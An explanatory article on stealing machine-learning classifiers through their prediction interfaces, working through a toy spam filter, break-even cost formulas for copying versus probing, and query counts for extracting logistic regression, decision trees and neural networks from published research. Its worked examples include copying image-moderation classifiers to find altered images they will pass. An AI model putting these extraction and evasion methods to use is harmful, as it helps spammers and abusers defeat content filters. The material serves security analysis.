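# The Costs of Stealing a Classifier, and Which Defences Raise Them

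## What does it mean to steal a classifier, and why would anyone do it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might separate spam from legitimate email, malicious files from harmless ones, or photographs a website will publish from those it won't. Companies build classifiers by training, which means adjusting a program's internal numbers until its answers fit a large set of examples, usually ones that people have already sorted. Many companies then sell access to the classifier over the internet. The customer sends an input, pays a small fee for the answer and never sees the program itself. In model extraction, or model stealing, an attacker collects enough of these answers to build a second program that behaves like the first, without having to break into a server.

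A spam filter with two features is enough to show how this works. Suppose the filter counts the links in a message (L) and the exclamation marks (E), and computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(L + E/2 − 4))

The score is the filter's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the message is spam. A message with one link and two exclamation marks scores 0.12; one with six links and four exclamation marks scores 0.98. The operator has to pick a threshold, and every message that scores above it is labelled "spam". Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with a similar filter. With the threshold at 0.5, the label changes where L + E/2 = 4. On a graph with links on one axis and exclamation marks on the other, that equation is a straight line, called the decision boundary. It separates the messages that go to the junk folder from those that reach the inbox. Real classifiers have far more features,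 and their boundaries often aren't straight, but the terms mean the same thing.

### Two routes past the same filter

The classifier under attack is the target, and what the attacker builds is the copy. (The literature is untidy about this. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of the field, prefer "substitute model" and list eleven other names for it, among them surrogate, knockoff and clone.)

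Suppose the filter blocks an advertiser's message that has six links and four exclamation marks. The advertiser wants a version that gets through with as few changes as possible.

One way is to test messages on the filter itself. The advertiser deletes a link, sends the message to an account behind the filter, checks where it lands, and repeats. The versions with five, four and three links land in the junk folder, and the version with two gets through. Three of these four queries are flagged queries, meaning that the target classified them as bad, and the operator may hold them against the account that sent them. This is paid probing, a search on the target itself in which every step requires a fee, takes time or risks getting caught. The advertiser has to search again for the next advertisement.

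The other way starts with messages the advertiser does not want to send. An empty message scores 0.0180, a message with one link 0.0474, and a message with one exclamation mark 0.0293. The filter flags none of them. Converting each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)) undoes the curve in the formula and gives −4, −3 and −3.5. The advertiser now has the whole filter, because the constant is −4, a link adds 1, and an exclamation mark adds 0.5. Collecting answers in bulk like this is called harvesting, whether the attacker pays for the answers or gathers ones the target already exposes. Testing messages on the copy, on one's own machine, is called local search. The advertiser can now test a million variants of a thousand advertisements without sending another query, and the operator sees none of these tests.

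The toy example makes copying look easier than it usually is, because its filter has only three unknown numbers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) applied the same method to logistic regression, the standard name for a classifier of this form, and showed that copying one with d features takes d + 1 scores. A filter with hundreds of thousands of features therefore takes hundreds of thousands of queries. For large neural networks, the attacker usually trains a copy on the target's answers, much as the owner trained the target on human answers, and gets an approximation.

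The same paper has a more balanced comparison of the routes, using a face-recognition model that covered 40 people. Fredrikson and colleagues had earlier attacked the model by querying it repeatedly to find the image that scored highest for a given person, which reconstructed a face from the training data. This took about 20,600 queries a face, or around 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues instead used 41,216 queries to make a copy and searched that. Since the copy took about as many queries as two faces, an attacker who wanted only one face would have done better to query the original directly, but one who wanted all 40 saved about 95% of the queries. The saving in time was much smaller. Searching the copy took little time, but making it took ten hours of computation and up to another hour for the queries, compared with sixteen hours for 40 direct searches.

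### Where the idea came from

The earliest work in this line, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), was about probing. Lowd and Meek imagined a spammer who sends messages to a test account and watches which ones the filter blocks. Every word the spammer adds or disguises weakens the sales pitch, so the spammer looks for the message that gets through with the least damage to the pitch. Lowd and Meek explicitly did not make a perfect model of the filter the goal. They tested the search on simulated filters with almost 290,000 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. It succeeded in most runs, though it often took many thousands of queries.

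Eleven years later, Tramèr and colleagues studied an attack on companies that sell predictions and named it model extraction. Lowd and Meek's spammer learned only whether a message got through, but the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned precise scores along with the labels, which made the attacker's task easier. The team trained models in its own accounts at Amazon and BigML, attacked them from outside, and produced copies that agreed with the originals on every input tested.

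Most of the literature dates from after that paper. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) counted 97 papers that introduce methods for copying a model's behaviour. Almost half of them, 47, attack image classifiers, most often ones trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Oliynyk and colleagues describe the work on everything else as scattered. Attackers have an obvious reason to copy spam and fraud filters, but many of the measurements of copying come from other kinds of classifier.

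### Why anyone would bother

The simplest reason to steal a classifier is to stop paying for its predictions. Google's minimum price in 2016 was $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and the two-class logistic models that Tramèr and colleagues copied needed 41 queries on average, so a copy cost less than ten cents and later predictions carried no fee. Current prices are of the same order. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists a tenth of a cent per image for the first million images a month, and less per image above that, for services that include detecting content that needs moderation. At those rates, ten million images a month cost $7,200, while a thousand cost $1. Small users of text classifiers may pay nothing, since Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* lists text moderation in units of 100 characters, with the first 50,000 units free each month. Saving money is therefore a motive for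 bulk users, who must also account for the cost of running the copy.

Other attackers want a classifier of their own without having to build one. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) splits the cost of building one into collecting data, labelling it and training the model, and counts a theft as successful if it costs less than development would have. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model whose hardware cost $61,000 per training run, and adds that finding the right design often costs more than the final run. The thief most clearly saves on labelling, because the target's outputs replace labels from human annotators, but still needs inputs to send and has to train the copy. Shafran and colleagues tested whether attackers actually save this way and found that they often don't,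 because the attacks that work well tend to assume the attacker already has data much like the target's own.

Other attackers, such as spammers, fraudsters and malware authors, want inputs that the target misjudges rather than the classifier itself, and a copy lets them search for these inputs in private. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes two strategies that are available even when the defender keeps the model secret. In a query attack, the attacker pays to probe the deployed system and adapts to its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares inputs on one classifier and tries them on another, hoping they still work. Any classifier for the same task might do for the preparation, but copying the target improves the odds. Surveys still treat model extraction as a current threat. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation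 Model Era*, make it one of the four branches of their threat taxonomy, partly because a copy helps with other attacks. One of these is recovering private training data, as in the face example, which also needs a long search that the attacker would rather run on a copy.

### A good copy for one purpose is a poor one for another

Jagielski and colleagues separate two measures of success:

accuracy = the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true class

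fidelity = the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same class as the target

Accuracy and fidelity are different goals whenever the target makes mistakes. If a target spam filter labels 90 of 100 messages correctly and the copy labels 95 correctly, the two disagree only where one is right and the other is wrong, because there are only two labels. That happens on 5 to 15 messages, so fidelity is between 85% and 95%. To reach 100% fidelity, the copy would have to reproduce all ten of the target's errors, which would lower its accuracy to 90%.

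*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the choice between accuracy and fidelity with a straight boundary that misclassifies four points. One candidate copy has a slightly different line but misclassifies the same four points, so its fidelity on those data is perfect. Another classifies every point correctly, which makes it a better classifier but a less faithful copy. Someone who wants to stop paying fees, or to own a classifier without paying to build it, should take the accurate copy. A spammer should take the faithful one, because the spammer is looking for the target's errors. The extreme case of fidelity is functional equivalence, where copy and target agree on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues prove that achieving this would take an exponential number of queries for some networks.

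On ordinary inputs, the distinction between accuracy and fidelity can seem unimportant. One of their copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 93.3% accuracy and 94.0% fidelity. The two measures can't differ much when the target is seldom wrong, and this target was right 95.75% of the time.

It matters a good deal on inputs that are out of the ordinary. In another experiment, the same team trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing. They generously assumed that the attacker knows the details of the target's training, so only the random choices made during training differed. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of normal test pictures, but on only 67.1% of adversarial ones, which have small alterations designed to make the target err. On random noise, they agreed 60.2% of the time. A spammer therefore can't rely much on a high fidelity figure measured on everyday mail,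 because the messages a spammer cares about have been tampered with.

### What sets the cost

Four quantities decide whether any of this is worth doing: the price per query, the number of queries, the transfer rate and the lifetime.

Oliynyk and colleagues suggest in their 2025 paper that published query fees can give a lower bound on the cost of stealing a model. It is only a lower bound because queries also take time (Tramèr and colleagues waited about half a second for each answer from BigML) and, as Jagielski and Papernot point out, a large number of them may give the attacker away. For a spammer with one account, having a query flagged may be much worse than paying the fee.

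The number of queries an attacker needs depends on how complicated the target is, how much each answer reveals and what data the attacker already has. A prober has to make new queries for each new message, while a copier makes nearly all of them at the start.

The transfer rate is the share of inputs found by local search that have the same effect on the target. If it is one half, the attacker has to send two candidates on average for each success, and the failures may be flagged. Oliynyk and colleagues compared twelve papers that report transfer rates and found that the largest permitted change to an image ranged from 0.01 in one paper to 0.90 in another. Bigger changes generally transfer more easily, so a high published rate may reflect the size of the changes more than the quality of the copy. Attackers who only want a free classifier can ignore the transfer rate and look at accuracy.

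The copy's lifetime is how long it stays useful before the target or its interface changes too much. It limits the number of uses over which an attacker can spread the initial outlay. Someone who copied a photo classifier to save on fees may hardly notice when the original changes, because the copy still sorts photographs as well as before. But a spammer's copy is useful only while it resembles the filter currently in service. In 2005, Lowd and Meek raised but did not answer the question of whether anything a spammer learns about a filter still helps once the operator has retrained it on newer mail.

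## When is a copy cheaper than probing the target directly?

A copy costs the attacker more up front than paid probing, but each use after that costs very little, whereas continued probing is expensive. The copy is cheaper overall if the attacker plans more than a certain number of uses, called the break-even count.

### Deriving the break-even count

Call an input useful if it has the effect on the target that the attacker wants, such as an advertisement that gets through a spam filter. The calculation needs five quantities:

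- c, the cost of one query to the target
- q, the number of queries that paid probing takes to find one useful input
- Q, the number of queries it takes to build a copy
- K, the copy's other fixed costs, such as computing and labour
- s, the transfer rate

An attacker who wants n useful inputs and probes for them makes nq queries. An attacker who copies first spends Qc + K before finding anything. Local search then costs almost nothing, but only a share s of its results work on the target, so each success takes 1/s attempts on average. The two totals are

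probing = nqc

copying = Qc + K + nc/s

and they are equal when n is

n* = (Qc + K) / (c(q − 1/s))

The numerator is the initial outlay on the copy, and the denominator is the saving on each input afterwards. If q is no larger than 1/s, there is no saving, so copying is never cheaper than probing the target directly, however many inputs the attacker wants.

The two-feature spam filter can be used to check the formula. The advertiser needed four queries to find a version that got through, or three scores to copy the filter exactly, so q = 4, Q = 3 and s = 1. Counting only queries, n* = 3/(4 − 1) = 1. Both routes take four queries for the first advertisement, and copying takes fewer in total from the second onwards.

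In a real case, the face-recognition attack, the copy took about as many queries as two direct searches. The search on the copy produced the face, so the attacker had nothing to send back to the target. The 1/s term therefore drops out, and the break-even count is two faces. Measured in hours, the break-even count is about 27 faces, because Tramèr and colleagues put a direct search at 24 minutes a face, while computing the copy took ten hours. Those ten hours are spent once, however many faces the attacker recovers, and including them raises the break-even count more than tenfold.

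The variable n counts separate searches, so a spammer who finds one wording that gets through and sends it to a million people has n = 1. Copying becomes attractive when the attacker needs many different inputs before the target changes, for instance because the operator blocks each one soon after it appears.

### An illustrative example

Image moderation is a convenient example because several companies publish a price for it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists $1.50 per 1,000 images for detecting explicit content, after 1,000 free images a month. Suppose an attacker wants altered images that a moderation classifier at that price will pass, and that:

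- c = $0.0015
- q = 1,750, close to the median that Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report for one probing method
- Q = 50,000, the top of the range in which Oliynyk and colleagues found most copying experiments in their review of the literature
- K = $500
- s = 0.3

Only the price comes from an actual moderation service. The two query counts come from experiments on other image classifiers, and K and s are assumptions.

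Probing costs about $2.63 per useful image (1,750 × $0.0015). The copy costs $575 up front ($75 in queries and $500 in other expenses), then half a cent per useful image. The copy therefore saves $2.62 per useful image and breaks even at about 220 useful images ($575 ÷ $2.62).

For 100 images, then, the attacker should probe, at a cost of $262.50 against $575.50. For 1,000 images, probing costs $2,625 and copying $580.

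Some attackers pay nothing extra for the answers. A company that already pays to have its users' photographs moderated, for example, receives thousands of answers through normal use and can train a copy on them. Removing the $75 in query fees lowers n* only to about 190, because most of the initial outlay goes to other expenses.

### The option of giving up

The break-even count tells the attacker which route is cheaper, but the cheaper route may still cost more than the inputs are worth. If each useful image is worth v dollars, probing makes sense only when v is above $2.63. Copying makes sense when v is above half a cent and the attacker wants more than

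(Qc + K) / (v − c/s)

images. If an image is worth $1, the attacker needs to want at least 578 of them. If it is worth ten cents, the figure is 6,053.

Copying therefore makes some attacks worthwhile that nobody would carry out by probing, as well as saving money for people who would otherwise probe. An operator who has made probing too expensive for images worth $1 each may still face attackers who want enough of them to justify building a copy.

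The formula doesn't account for the attacker's ability to stop probing early. An attacker who stops after ten images has spent about $26, whereas one who builds a copy has already spent $575 by the time they find that it doesn't work or that the images don't sell. An attacker who is unsure about either should choose the copy only if they expect to want well over 220 images.

### Which quantity matters most

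Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by c makes it easier to see what drives the result:

n* = (Q + K/c) / (q − 1/s)

The term K/c is the number of queries that the fixed costs would have bought. In the example, $500 would have bought 333,333 queries, nearly seven times the 50,000 that went into the copy. Halving or doubling one quantity at a time gives these break-even counts, against 220 in the example:

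| Quantity and its value in the example | n* if halved | n* if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per useful input by probing, q = 1,750 | 440 | 110 |
| Fixed costs, K = $500 | 124 | 410 |
| Price, $1.50 per 1,000 queries | 410 | 124 |
| Queries for the copy, Q = 50,000 | 205 | 248 |
| Transfer rate, s = 0.3 | 220 | 219 |

The efficiency of probing has the largest effect on the break-even count, n*, and varies widely in practice. Across the six combinations of probing method and type of alteration that Debenedetti and colleagues compare, the median number of queries ranged from 328, which gives an n* of about 1,180, to 9,731, which gives 39. Differences in efficiency don't explain all of that range, because the study measured the size of the alteration to the image in two ways, and the methods with the lowest and highest medians were measured differently. The formula also uses an average,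 whereas the study gives medians. If a few images take far more queries than the rest, the average is higher than the median and the true break-even count is lower.

Fixed costs matter almost as much, but nobody publishes them. In the example, raising the fixed cost K from $0 to $5,000 raises the break-even count from 29 to over 1,900.

A higher price makes both routes more expensive, but it lowers the break-even count, n*, because probing uses far more queries per image and the fixed costs don't rise with the price. At ten times Google's price, n* falls from 220 to 48. It can't fall below 29, because as the price rises the fixed costs become negligible and only the query counts matter. An operator who raises prices to deter attackers will therefore deter some altogether and give others a reason to switch from probing to copying.

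Actual prices are mostly at or below the one in the example. AWS charges $1.00 per 1,000 images for the first million a month, which makes n* about 315. Microsoft launched its Azure moderation service in 2023 at $1.50, and Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, a guide to Azure's costs, now lists $0.75, with 5,000 free images a month. If the guide is right, the price cut raised the break-even count from 220 to 410. The free allowance helps both kinds of attacker a little. One who probes the target directly can use it to find almost three useful images a month, and one who builds a copy can use it to make all 50,000 queries in ten months, if the target doesn't change in that time.

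Some classifiers cost nothing to query. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one for text and images that is free, subject to a rate limit, and returns scores as well as labels. When c is zero dollars, a copy saves no fees and so can't repay its cost. The attacker is then limited by time, and the same formula works with c and K in days. Suppose, for illustration, that a service allows 10,000 queries a day and that building the copy takes three days of other work. Probing then yields a useful image about every four hours, the copy takes eight days in total to build, and the break-even count is 46.

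Fees are also a poor measure of c when a query can get an account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that flagged queries cost an attacker much more than others. In each probing attack they measured, at least half the queries were flagged. A copier can collect labels with innocent images and risk a penalty only on the few candidates that fail, so such penalties lower the break-even count.

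The number of queries used to make the copy, Q, matters less than its prominence in the research suggests. Cutting Q from 50,000 to 1,000 only lowers n* to 191. Q becomes important when it reaches the millions, as in some attacks that use only artificial images. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists several that made 20 million queries. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that would cost $30,000 and raise n* to about 11,600.

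### Why the transfer rate may matter more than it seems

According to the table, an attacker can almost ignore the transfer rate. Even if only 1% of candidates worked, n* would be 232, because sending 100 candidates is still far less work than making 1,750 queries.

That depends on the assumption, built into the term 1/s, that after one candidate fails the next has the same chance of success. This may well be false, because if the copy's decision boundary is in the wrong place around a particular photograph, every candidate based on that photograph may fail for the same reason.

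At the other extreme, a second candidate for the same photograph never works if the first has failed. The attacker's best plan is then to try one candidate and fall back on probing if it fails. Each useful image costs one query, plus another q queries in a share 1 − s of cases. The saving per image falls to c(sq − 1), so

n* = (Q + K/c) / (sq − 1)

With s = 0.3, the break-even count is about 730, more than three times the original answer. With s = 0.16, the highest rate that Oliynyk and colleagues saw when they tested very small alterations, it is about 1,370. With s = 0.01, it is about 23,000. In this version of the formula, the transfer rate matters as much as the efficiency of probing, since only their product appears.

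Real attacks probably fall between the two extremes, so the figure of 220 is somewhat optimistic for the copier. An attacker who wants 300 images would take a risk by relying on it.

### Copying to avoid fees

The calculation is simpler for someone who only wants the target's predictions without paying for them. Each prediction takes one query, and a copy's predictions don't have to go back to the target for testing. The direct route costs nc, the copy costs Qc + K, and the break-even count is

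n* = Q + K/c

If there are no other costs, copying is cheaper for anyone who wants more than Q predictions, where Q is the number of queries the copy took. Tramèr and colleagues applied this reasoning to BigML in 2016. BigML let customers charge each other for predictions from decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests on its features. The team trained a tree on a public set of German credit records, then copied it from a second account with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. They concluded that anyone who wanted more than 1,150 predictions had an economic incentive to copy the tree first.

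This case favoured the attacker because BigML answered queries with some features left blank and the tree was small. Without blank features, the attack needed 1,722 queries. In simulations on eight trees from BigML's public gallery, the number of queries ranged from 1,150 to 29,609, and a tree for detecting spam took 21,808.

The team's copies of four models at Amazon were even cheaper, at $0.03 to $0.15 each. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per prediction, and each copy took between 278 and 1,485 queries. The slowest attack lasted two and a half minutes. These figures are a decade old and come from small models on services that returned precise scores, so they are a poor guide to the price of copying a large image classifier today.

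They also assume that K is zero, but the attacker's time can cost more than all the queries in the attack. Suppose the attacker spends one hour and values it at $50. At Amazon's 2016 price, $50 bought 500,000 predictions, so including that hour raises the break-even count from at most 1,485 to more than 500,000. On BigML, where 1,000 queries cost at least $0.10 to $5 depending on the customer's subscription, it raises the count from 1,150 to between 11,150 and 501,150.

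Running the copy costs money too. In one of AWS's pricing examples, a customer's own image classifier processes 440,000 pictures in 44 hours of computing at $4 an hour, which is $0.40 per 1,000. If the attacker in the moderation example ran the copy at that cost, and wanted to avoid the prediction fees rather than get images past the filter, the copy would save $1.10 per 1,000 pictures. The attacker would then have to classify about 523,000 pictures to recover the $575, compared with 220 useful inputs for an attacker who wants to get past the filter.

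The largest customers do not always gain the most from a copy. AWS's price for moderating images falls with volume, to $0.25 per 1,000 for those beyond the first 35 million in a month. Running the copy on AWS's own machines would cost $0.40 per 1,000, so a thief with that much traffic would need cheaper computing to save money by moving the images above that threshold to the copy.

### What published costs leave out

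Researchers usually report only the query fees as the cost of attacking a public service. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their review that these figures omit the cost of training the copy and of finding a suitable architecture (the internal layout of the neural network) and training settings. They consider the full price of creating a model an open question. In terms of the formula, researchers report Qc but omit K, which makes up 87% of the initial outlay in the moderation example.

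The computing part of K is probably modest for an ordinary image classifier. AWS charges $1 an hour to train a customer's own classifier and says that 90% of these classifiers need less than 24 hours, so a single training run would usually cost under $24. Most of the $500 in the example would then be for labour and repeated runs, but it would cover little labour. At $50 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $2,000, which raises n* to about 790, and a month of full-time work raises it to about 3,000. K should include only the extra work that copying requires, because a prober also has to set up software. K is also lower for anyone who can reuse existing code, such as the code that Tramèr and colleagues published.

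Copying a classifier can take a lot of labour, partly because the attacker doesn't know in advance which architecture to use. *Attackers Can Do Better* trained three classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in 180 ways, varying the copy's architecture, the data and the number of queries. In one comparison, the attacker had 1,000 labels from a large target network and pictures from the target's own data set. A copy with a small architecture, SimpleNet, agreed with the target on 51% of test pictures, while one with a larger architecture, ResNet-18, agreed on 82.5%. Part of the difference arose because the ResNet-18 copy began from a network already trained on another large image collection.

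The largest architecture wasn't always the best either. ResNet-34, the target's own architecture, reached 78.7% with 1,000 labels and took the lead only with many more. An attacker with 1,000 labels who had learned the target's architecture and used it would have done slightly worse than with ResNet-18.

With 45,000 labels, the three copies agreed with the target on between 91.4% and 93.5% of pictures, so the choice among them hardly mattered. At $1.50 per 1,000, the additional 44,000 labels would cost $66, little more than the cost of an hour of the attacker's time in the example. Where queries are cheap and unrestricted, buying more labels may be a better use of money than searching for a better design. Some researchers try to minimise the number of queries, but queries often cost less than the attacker's time.

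Failed attempts also add to K. An attacker can limit this cost, as Tramèr and colleagues describe, by collecting one set of answers and testing several guesses about the target against it. A wrong guess then takes more work but no further queries. They used successive guesses on Amazon's service, whose documentation didn't fully describe how it processed its inputs. The 15-cent bill doesn't include the time this took. If an attacker needs three attempts at $500 each before one works, and reuses the same 50,000 answers, the break-even count in the moderation example rises from 220 to about 600.

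An attacker can't easily tell from published work how often attempts fail. Oliynyk and colleagues urge researchers to publish negative results, partly so that others don't repeat the same failures. Until more of them do, an attacker who reads the literature will see mostly successful attempts and tend to underestimate K.

Finding out whether an attempt has failed also takes queries. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, the attacker sets aside 5,000 pictures to check the copy, and measuring agreement on them takes 5,000 answers from the target. The stated budgets count only the pictures used for training, so an attack listed at 1,000 queries would need 6,000 if the attacker checked it this way. At moderation prices the extra queries cost only $7.50, but they could matter to an attacker who has to stay under a query limit.

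The check can also be wrong. When the attacker used artificial pictures from an image generator, a copy trained on 1,000 labels agreed with its target on 91% of the attacker's own test pictures but only 66% of real ones, because the generated pictures were too easy. With a public collection of real photographs that were harder than the target's, the check showed 78% agreement when the true figure was nearly 90%. An attacker who overestimates agreement would stop training too early and have more candidates fail later, while one who underestimates it might keep spending money on a copy that is already good enough.

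## How many queries does it take to copy a classifier?

The break-even formulas treat Q, the number of queries used to make a copy, as given. In published attacks, Q ranges from three queries to 30 million. It varies mostly with the kind of model under attack, but also with what the attacker can send and what the target returns.

### Logistic regression

The advertiser in the toy example undid the curve in each score to recover the sum behind it. For any logistic regression with d features x, a weight w for each and a constant b, a score of p gives

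ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the features x and can compute the left-hand side from the score. That leaves d weights and one constant to find. Each answer gives one linear equation, so d + 1 answers determine all the unknowns, provided none of the equations follows from the others.

The advertiser used nearly empty messages, but ordinary ones work just as well. Suppose the same filter returns these scores:

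| Links | Exclamation marks | Score p | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1192 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.2689 | −1 |

The third message has two more exclamation marks than the first, and its sum is higher by 1, so an exclamation mark adds 0.5. The second has one more link and one fewer exclamation mark than the first, and its sum is higher by 0.5, so a link adds 1. Putting both weights into the first row gives −2 = 1 + 2 × 0.5 + b, so b is −4.

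Two messages would not have been enough, because a filter with weights of 2 and 1.5 and a constant of −7 gives the same scores as the real one for the first two rows. Three messages can also be too few if they lie on a straight line. For example, if each message has one more link and one more exclamation mark than the last, the third equation only gives the sum of the two weights, 1.5, again.

Random inputs almost never line up like this, so Tramèr and colleagues used random ones. Copying their largest two-class model took 113 queries, and the copies' scores differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. Since no query depends on an earlier answer, the attacker can send them all in one batch. The number of queries also doesn't depend on how much data the target was trained on. A model with 100 features takes 101 queries to copy whether its owner trained it on a thousand emails or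 a billion.

Copying a classifier takes more queries if the service transforms the inputs in a way the attacker doesn't know. One of the models that Tramèr and colleagues copied at Amazon had two features, so three queries should have been enough, but the attack took 278. Amazon's service sorted each input number into a bin and gave each bin its own weight, so the attacker had to find the edges of the bins by testing different inputs.

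With more than two classes, the model has a set of weights for each class, or c(d + 1) unknowns for c classes. The equations are no longer linear, but the software that trains such models can also solve them. Each answer now contains c scores, so the attacker learns more from each query. For a five-class model with 530 unknowns, 265 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on at least 99.9% of test inputs, and 530 queries produced one that agreed on all of them.

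### Decision trees

Equation solving doesn't work on a decision tree, because a tree's score doesn't change smoothly with the input. The tree's tests lead each input to a leaf, which holds a label and a score that the service computed from the training examples that reached that leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. If the score has many decimal places, it is nearly unique to that leaf and can usually be used to identify it.

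Suppose a spam filter is a decision tree that gives 0.93 to any message with more than four links, 0.61 to other messages with more than seven exclamation marks, and 0.07 to the rest. The attacker starts with a message that has two links and one exclamation mark, and gets 0.07. With 100 links the score is 0.93, so the tree must split on the number of links. The attacker tries 51 links, then 26, and keeps halving the gap. In fewer than ten queries, this shows that the score changes between four and five links. The same search on exclamation marks finds the other threshold. Each new score reveals a leaf, which the attacker explores in the same way, stopping when no new leaves appear.

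A decision tree takes more queries to copy the more leaves and features it has. Of the eight public trees that Tramèr and colleagues tried, a tree for tax data with 318 leaves, all with distinct scores, needed the most. Copying it exactly took 101,057 queries. The attacker has to wait for most answers before choosing the next query, so at BigML's half a second per answer this would take about 14 hours.

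Leaves that share a label and a score cause errors, because the attacker may cross from one to another without noticing. A tree built from a survey about steak had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The attack missed many of the leaves and stopped after 3,652 queries. The copy agreed with the target on 92% of test inputs.

BigML accepted inputs with blank features, which solved most of this problem. When a feature was missing, the tree stopped at the question about it and returned the score stored at that point. An attacker could send a blank input, fill in one feature at a time to see which one the first question used, and work down the tree layer by layer. This reduced the number of queries for the tax tree to 29,609 and, with 4,013 queries, produced a copy of the steak tree that made no errors in testing.

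### Straight boundaries from labels alone

If a linear classifier returns only labels, an answer shows which side of the boundary an input is on but not how far away it is. The attacker can no longer solve for the weights exactly and has to settle for some error, ε. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, describe an attack that needs on the order of

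d log(1/ε)

labels. They scale the target's list of weights, w, and the copy's, ŵ, to length one, and define ε as the distance between them, ‖w − ŵ‖. When ε is small, it is almost the same as the angle between the two boundaries in radians. An ε of 0.0001 is an angle of about 0.006 degrees. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, target and copy would then disagree on about one in 31,000.

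The logarithm comes from choosing each query based on earlier answers. Take a filter with one feature, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an unknown threshold. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it each time, so ten labels locate the threshold to within a thousandth. An attacker who queries random points needs on the order of a thousand labels before two points land close enough on either side of the threshold to match that precision. Locating it to within a millionth takes 20 labels with midpoint queries and roughly a million with random ones. Random querying takes more labels because most random points are so far from the threshold that the attacker could have predicted their labels from earlier answers.

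With more features, the attacker keeps track of all the boundaries that fit the answers so far and picks an input that about half of them would label "spam". This input is close to where the true boundary could be, and either answer rules out about half the candidates.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 features. They needed 900 labels to reach an ε of 0.0001, compared with 65 scores for equation solving. At Amazon's old price, 900 labels would cost nine cents. With random inputs, the theoretical number of labels is on the order of d/ε, where ε is now the share of inputs that the copy gets wrong. For one error in 10,000, that is 640,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

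No method can do much better than 900 queries. About (1/ε)^(d − 1) directions are far enough apart to count as different, and each label can at best halve the candidates, so any method needs at least about (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) labels to succeed reliably, or about 840 for this classifier.

The bound assumes that the attacker can query any point, which is not always realistic. For example, an email can't contain 2.37 links. The filter would also label queries near the boundary as spam about half the time, so a spammer who copied it this way would have hundreds of queries flagged. If the filter returned scores, the spammer could copy it using only harmless messages.

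Choosing queries also helps with curved boundaries. To copy kernel support vector machines, a common type of classifier with a curved boundary, Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated random points, queried the one closest to the current copy's boundary, retrained the copy and repeated. They needed 5 to 224 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues.

### Neural networks and real photographs

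Equation solving still works on a very small neural network. Tramèr and colleagues copied one with 20 hidden units (the intermediate values a network computes between input and output) and 2,225 unknown parameters. With half as many queries as parameters, the copy agreed with the target on 98.2% of test inputs and 94.3% of random ones. With five queries per parameter, both figures were above 99.9%. But the solver can get stuck on a wrong answer, and modern networks are far larger. ResNet-34 has about 21 million parameters, so five queries for each would total 105 million and cost $157,500 at $1.50 per 1,000. Even then, the solver might not find the right parameters.

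Most attackers therefore train their own network on the target's outputs instead of trying to recover its weights. *Knockoff Nets*, by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), is the best-known early example. The attacker sends the target a large collection of ordinary photographs, which need not be related to the target's task, and uses the outputs as training labels.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measured how the result depends on the number of labels. This is how often their copies agreed with a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, when the target returned labels only:

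| Labels | Pictures from the target's own data set | Similar photographs | Artificial pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 73.4% |
| 20,000 | 92.4% | 87.5% | 76.2% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

Most of a copy's agreement with its target comes from the first thousand labels. With pictures of the same kind as the target's, the next 9,000 labels add 8.5 percentage points and the 35,000 after that add only 2.4. Unrelated photographs are less efficient. The best result Oliynyk and colleagues list for them with fewer than 40,000 labels is 84% agreement, from 30,000, and another team needed 120,000 to reach 85%.

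Attackers need fewer queries when the target returns scores. With scores, Jagielski and colleagues needed only 4,000 queries to make the copy with 94.0% fidelity mentioned earlier, and 1,000 to make another with 91.4%. But they also had pictures from the target's own data set and a training method that also learns from pictures the target has never labelled. Their target was a different network too, so scores don't explain the whole difference.

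The curve flattens partly because the copies hardly learn the target's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues gave one copy the target's architecture and 45,000 labels. It matched 98.4% of the target's correct answers but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. Since the target was right 93.6% of the time, overall agreement still came to 93.5%. That figure greatly overstates the copy's usefulness to a spammer, who needs to predict the target's mistakes.

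### Artificial inputs

An attacker with no suitable photographs can generate inputs instead, but random noise works poorly. In *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) ran a noise attack with 20 million queries against a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy agreed with its target on 31% of test pictures.

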